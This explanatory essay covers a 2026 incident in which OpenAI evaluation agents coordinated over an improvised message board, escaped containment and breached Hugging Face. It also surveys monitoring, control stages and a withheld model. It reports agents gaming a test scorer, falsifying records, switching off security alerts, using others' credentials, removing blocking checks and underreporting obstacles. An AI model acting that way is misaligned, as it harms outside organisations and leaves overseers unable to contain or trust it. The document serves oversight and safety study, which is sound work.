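OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the day its investigators connected the company's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need, and that it had left out many of the protections in customers' versions. Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's posts do not identify it as the model that had posted on GitHub.

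| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage, and security staff repair the service, which also wipes the message board |
| July 8 | Testing resumes, and agents again find ways to communicate and to reach the internet |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
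| July 13–19 | Agents move further into OpenAI's own research systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI alert leads investigators to the agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents obtained limited private data and internal credentials, and entered an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform.

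An OpenAI team had seen the warning signs more than six weeks before the attack. The people who handled the July outage did not know what the messages between agents meant, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem and testing went on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The earlier calculations assume that a developer starts correcting a failure as soon as somebody recognises it, but here the people who saw the failure were not the people who could stop the tests.

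### How many agents, and what they wanted

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Not every agent that found the message board took part, and OpenAI quotes some that called the activity unethical and left.

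Cooperation made the agents far more dangerous than a test of a single agent would suggest. As an invented example, suppose each agent tries ten times to get past an obstacle, and each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. One agent has about a 1% chance of getting through. Among 1,200 agents, about 12 will succeed, and if they can share what they learned, all 1,200 benefit. METR found that some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group.

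METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up the message board, but believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted the answers themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

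OpenAI's August post still lists looking up solutions online as a main cause, though it also describes the mistaken belief about the scorer. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers secret would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that will break into any system that might reveal how people grade it.

The test also gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. METR thinks many of the 198 had no solution because of unintended faults in the test. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would have been useful in the GitHub case too.

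METR's staff acknowledge limits to their report. They relied on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and their remit excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained records that agents had falsified, all on a small scale, which is a warning for any developer whose monitoring depends on such records.

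### When a test is not contained

Anthropic disclosed something similar in July. Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Decoder, citing METR, says Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from isolated environments to cheat on tasks.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta's models also reached real organisations during evaluations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

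All the models involved at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's breaches were undergoing offline evaluations rather than working for users. An offline evaluation keeps outsiders safe only if the developer can contain it, and hacking tests are the hardest to contain because the developer deliberately removes safeguards to see the most a model can do. Critics who want longer testing before release therefore also need to consider where that testing happens.

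The break-in is weaker evidence of how a model would behave with customers. OpenAI later built a test from the incident and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public chatbot could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Once again, the company was testing its own safeguards, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

Monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's coding agents, but not these evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This replay comes with figures, unlike the one for the long-running model, but OpenAI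 had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors.

An unplanned event on September 20 was a fairer test. An agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Detection had improved greatly since July, but staff were still slow to act. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

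### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off with "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, but the persistence that makes an agent useful had again taken it past its limits.

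This looks like a success for testing before release, since the fault affected no member of the public. It is less clear whether the summer's failures influenced the tests. OpenAI had announced in August that it was training models to stay within their original task and permissions. Its September 3 system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests of whether the model resists a planted temptation during difficult ExploitGym problems, and of unauthorised messages between agents. Both tests resemble what went wrong in July, so GPT-6.1 Astra plausibly faced them too.

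But Jain's statement gives no scores, names no test and does not mention Hugging Face. CBS News reports the decision alongside the summer's incidents without saying that one led to the other. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) says that OpenAI's November post on risk mentions both its pauses in training and its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but that isn't a causal claim either. If OpenAI showed that a test built from an internal failure had stopped the release, it would be the best evidence so far that limited use can protect the public.

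Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but wanted outside checks. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that training a model to pass the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that tests of one agent cannot always predict how many agents will behave when they interact. He also said that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

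OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. According to the safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still be better than the withheld model, since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the older public model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring.

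### Three stages

The next day OpenAI described the three stages that its safety reviews separate, and the protections it relies on in each.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, safety classifiers and monitoring |
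| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment and classifiers, with investigation of suspicious accounts afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because, in its view, alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. It keeps testing that isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. That is fast enough for most purposes, and judging by what happened in September, any delay is more likely to come from deciding to give the order.

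日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls giving a model to its staff a large change in risk. Before doing so, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it does, and replays past coding sessions with simulated tools. Once staff have the model, OpenAI monitors all its activity, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data elsewhere. The company uses alerts from this stage when deciding on public release.

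Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. It concedes that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

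### Employees as the first users

Limited internal use answers part of the objection about consent. Employees know they are using an unfinished model, can report faults to the people who built it, and lose little if it disappears the next day. Withdrawing GPT-4o upset people who had grown attached to it, whereas OpenAI lost some research time when it paused the long-running model. Real work may also give a more accurate view of a model's behavior than a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how people grade them respected warnings more often in actual use than in comparable tests. That fits the Hugging Face case, in which beliefs about a scorer drove much of the misconduct.

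However, employees can't consent on behalf of the people their agents reach. The contest on GitHub belonged to outsiders, and a model at this stage can use the open internet. Staff also give it access to the company's source code and systems, where a mistake may do more damage than in a customer's account. OpenAI disclosed that one agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Anthropic, quoted by Exame, says that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk.

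OpenAI acknowledges that its internal use reflects its researchers' habits, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. People who build AI mostly ask agents to write code and run experiments, and rarely to settle a relative's estate or manage a small shop's accounts. They are also quicker than most users to notice when an agent does something odd. Internal use is therefore a good way to find agents that break out of restrictions, because researchers' long, difficult tasks encourage that behavior, but it is poorly suited to finding harms that depend on an inexperienced user.

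Some faults can be found without human users. OpenAI also gives automated auditors a lot of computing power to vary tasks and look for misconduct. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing records to replace lost ones. A developer could run such audits before staff get the model, so that employees encounter only the faults the auditors missed. A waiting period before internal use, such as Anthropic's, would leave time for these audits.

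The remaining weakness is that the developer decides what counts as serious, what to publish and when to restore access. California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The courts have not yet tested that figure. OpenAI's policy lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, but an internal safety group settles disagreements.

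OpenAI has begun to let in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the assessors well chosen but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.
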